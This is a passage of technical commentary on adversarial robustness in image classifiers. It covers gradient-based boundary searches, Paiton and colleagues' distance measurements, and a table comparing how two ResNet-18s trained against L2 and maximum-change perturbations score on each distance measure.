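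A search can score near 100 without finding the true minimum, because the reference comes from the same pool of methods. These methods all follow gradients, so they may all overestimate the distance in a network that obscures its gradients.

Neither benchmark includes the solver Paiton and colleagues used. They expect a better solver to refine their measurements without changing the conclusions. This seems likely for the comparison between ordinary and robust training, since the first perturbation reached the boundary within 0.25 for 98 images in one network and 12 in the other. The growth from one perturbation to the next is less certain, because each search depends on the directions earlier searches happened to find.

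How distance is measured also matters. Scionis and colleagues included two ResNet-18s, one trained against perturbations of limited L2 size and the other against perturbations with a limited maximum change. They scored each network from 0 to 100 by how close its robustness came to the best in the collection.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Score for L2 distance | Score for maximum change |
|---|---|---|
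| Limited L2 size | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Limited maximum change | 56.4 | 70.7 |

This supports the view that training can strongly affect the boundary when the architecture stays the same. But whether the boundary is "farther away" depends on how distance is measured, because each network did better on the kind of distance used in its training. Paiton and colleagues measured L2 distances in networks trained against L2 perturbations, which is the comparison most favourable to adversarial training.

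They also chose their images to represent all classes equally, not for ambiguous predictions. An image with a small margin may be close to the boundary in one direction and far from it in the other 49, in which case a single rival feature may explain the ambiguity. It may also be close in all 50, so that many small changes would change the prediction. Applying the same method to images with small and large margins would show which case is more common.
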